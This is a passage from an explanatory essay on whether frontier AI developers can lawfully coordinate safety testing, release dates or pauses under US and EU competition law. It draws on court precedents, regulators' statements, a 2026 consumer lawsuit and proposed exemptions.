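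Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. That is plausible, but a developer's lawyers would hesitate to test it, because private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve.

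### From a common test to a joint delay

No court appears to have ruled on an agreement between AI developers about testing or release dates, so the last column of this table is a forecast.

| Agreement | What each developer gives up | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Common test | Very little, since it still decides what to sell and when | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Common publication date for test results | The chance to advertise its score early | Rule of reason, with some risk |
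| Common release date | The chance to sell a finished model early | Serious risk of outright condemnation |
| Joint delay | Development or sales for a time | The highest risk of outright condemnation |

Felstead thinks developers are unlikely to face serious legal trouble for testing one another's models and sharing incident reports. The main danger is that they may learn a rival's planned release dates or prices in the process. An outside examiner could run the tests and keep that information from the other developers.

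When rivals agree to publish on the same date, they restrict advertising. In 1999 the Supreme Court considered a dentists' association's limits on its members' advertising claims about price and quality. The Court refused to condemn the limits without a fuller analysis, partly because patients find it hard to check such claims and might benefit from the limits. An embargo on unchecked AI test scores has a similar justification. It would be easier to defend if it were short and let developers sell their models in the meantime, as MLPerf's embargo lets chip makers launch their chips.

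A common release date is much harder to defend. Even if a court weighed its effects, a plaintiff could argue that separate review periods would give examiners enough time and still let developers compete to finish first. But if the developers agreed on the length of those periods, they would still be agreeing to hold back finished products.

The legal risk of a joint delay depends on who makes the decision. Felstead applies competition law to the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Truly voluntary pauses carry little risk, while a contract between developers carries a lot. If each developer signs separately with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. Pausing because a law requires it is not a violation.

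Felstead points out that commitments, warnings to rivals, verification and penalties make a pause effective, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Developers can't solve this by keeping the terms vague, because each would then have less reason to trust the others to stop.

### Recruiting dates in court

Two American disputes about recruitment show how competition law can treat shared timetables. In 2002, medical graduates sued the organisers of the residency match and many hospitals. According to the court's opinion in *Jung v. Ass’n of Am. Med. Colls*, they alleged that three practices together kept residents' pay low: a match that stopped residents from negotiating, accreditation rules that made it hard to change hospitals, and the exchange of pay information between hospitals. In February 2004 the judge dismissed some defendants but let the central claim proceed.

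Two months later, Congress protected the match in a law about pension funding. The findings in the U.S. Code's *Confirmation of antitrust status of graduate medical resident matching programs* (2024) describe the earlier pressure on students to accept early offers as inefficient, chaotic and unfair. Congress therefore treated the harm from a hiring race as a reason to protect a coordinated system, though it did not protect agreements to fix residents' pay.

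The statute makes it lawful to run or join a match. The judge noted that this alone would not defeat the suit, because the graduates had never claimed that the match was illegal by itself, and lawful acts can form part of an unlawful conspiracy. But the statute also bars federal courts from admitting evidence of the match to support an antitrust claim, and the suit failed. If a law only declared shared AI tests lawful, a plaintiff could still cite them as part of a wider plan to slow releases.

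The National Association for College Admission Counseling had no such protection. Its ethics code barred colleges from offering special benefits, such as better housing, exclusively to students who applied early and promised to attend. After 1 May, the usual deadline for accepting a place, colleges could not recruit students who had committed to a competitor. Another rule limited how they could approach potential transfer students. The association dropped these rules in September 2019, during a Justice Department investigation. In December the department filed its case together with a settlement that barred the association from restoring the rules.

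Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the rules were illegal. The case ended the limits on competition around the 1 May deadline, but colleges still widely use the date. A shared day for publishing AI test results resembles that deadline, while a ban on selling a finished model before that day is closer to the rules the association gave up.

### Standards and sustainability in Europe

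The European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that bring enough benefits. Consumers must get a fair share of those benefits, the restrictions must be indispensable, and the agreement must leave substantial competition in the market.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard is usually acceptable if anyone affected can help write it, the process is transparent, companies are free not to follow it, and outsiders can use it on fair terms. A common AI test could meet these conditions.

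The guidelines also allow competitors to set sustainability standards, for example to phase out a polluting material. Among other conditions, participation must be voluntary and companies must be free to go beyond the standard. If the companies together hold more than 20% of the market, the agreement must also not significantly raise the products' price or reduce their quality. The Commission can count benefits to society if the people who benefit largely overlap with the product's customers. AI developers could argue that their users would share in the benefits of avoiding a disaster, but the guidelines don't give AI safety its own exemption.

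European law is stricter about agreements between rivals on when to introduce a technology. In 2016 the Commission fined truck makers about €2.9 billion for colluding over list prices, the timing of new emission technologies and how to pass on their cost. The fine covered all of this conduct, so it doesn't show how the Commission would have treated the timing alone.

### Anthropic's request and OpenAI's reply

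Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in his September essay that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

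Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Business Today, he believed the three companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety.

The two companies may both be right, because they were describing different kinds of cooperation. Developers probably don't need a waiver to share a test or warn one another about a flaw, but they would have good reason to want one before discussing how fast each may build or release its models.

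Officials mostly opposed an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that the combination would protect AI companies from competitors. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter said existing law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety.

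Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to issuing guidance. On 17 September he said the department was considering an update to its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any leading developer, but said none had asked. By 7 October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei, by contrast, described a narrow waiver, so the companies may have asked for more in private, or opponents may have exaggerated the request.

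The existing cybersecurity guidance dates from 2014. It covers technical information, such as signs of an attack, and would need a substantial extension to cover release dates. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew broader guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. The agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. They had apparently not issued a replacement by early December.

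Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI) on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Stan reports that their complaint relies on public statements and news reports, and not on internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

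The evidence of an agreement looks thin. Chief executives who publicly support a slower pace have not necessarily agreed on one, and courts require more than similar behaviour as proof. Anthropic's later delay doesn't prove a deal, since none of the other three had to match it. Still, the suit gives developers a reason to avoid discussing even a reasonable timetable in public, although secrecy would make an agreement look worse.

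### Who would benefit from legal protection

Felstead's 2025 paper proposes changing several laws and procedures to make safety cooperation less risky. One law guarantees the rule of reason for registered research ventures and can limit damages to the actual loss. It would probably cover joint AI tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review.

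Another precedent is the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information or giving assistance on the risks of frontier models. It would protect a developer that warns its rivals about a dangerous test result, but it probably wouldn't protect an agreement to release on the same day.

The Justice Department can also review a proposed agreement in advance. It may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. A favourable answer would help, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and so could the department if it changed its position. At least three people led the department's antitrust division in 2026, so developers have reason to worry about a change of policy.

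The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, surveyed antitrust experts. Most contributors opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another worried that if agencies could excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, they might start excusing it for other social goals.

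Smaller companies also fear that protection would shelter the leaders. AFP reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The companies making this objection have their own commercial interests, but a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a rival's model passes, even if it sincerely believes the threshold is necessary.

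The harm to smaller rivals depends on whom the agreement binds. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google delay only their own models, Cohere gains time to catch up, and most of the harm falls on customers. If governments or cloud companies then accept only models that have passed the group's tests, the group may be able to keep Cohere out of the market. Independent examiners and open membership would reduce that danger.

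The Law Reform Institute's draft would also let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. But a small developer that lost customers because of protected conduct would probably have no antitrust claim for damages.
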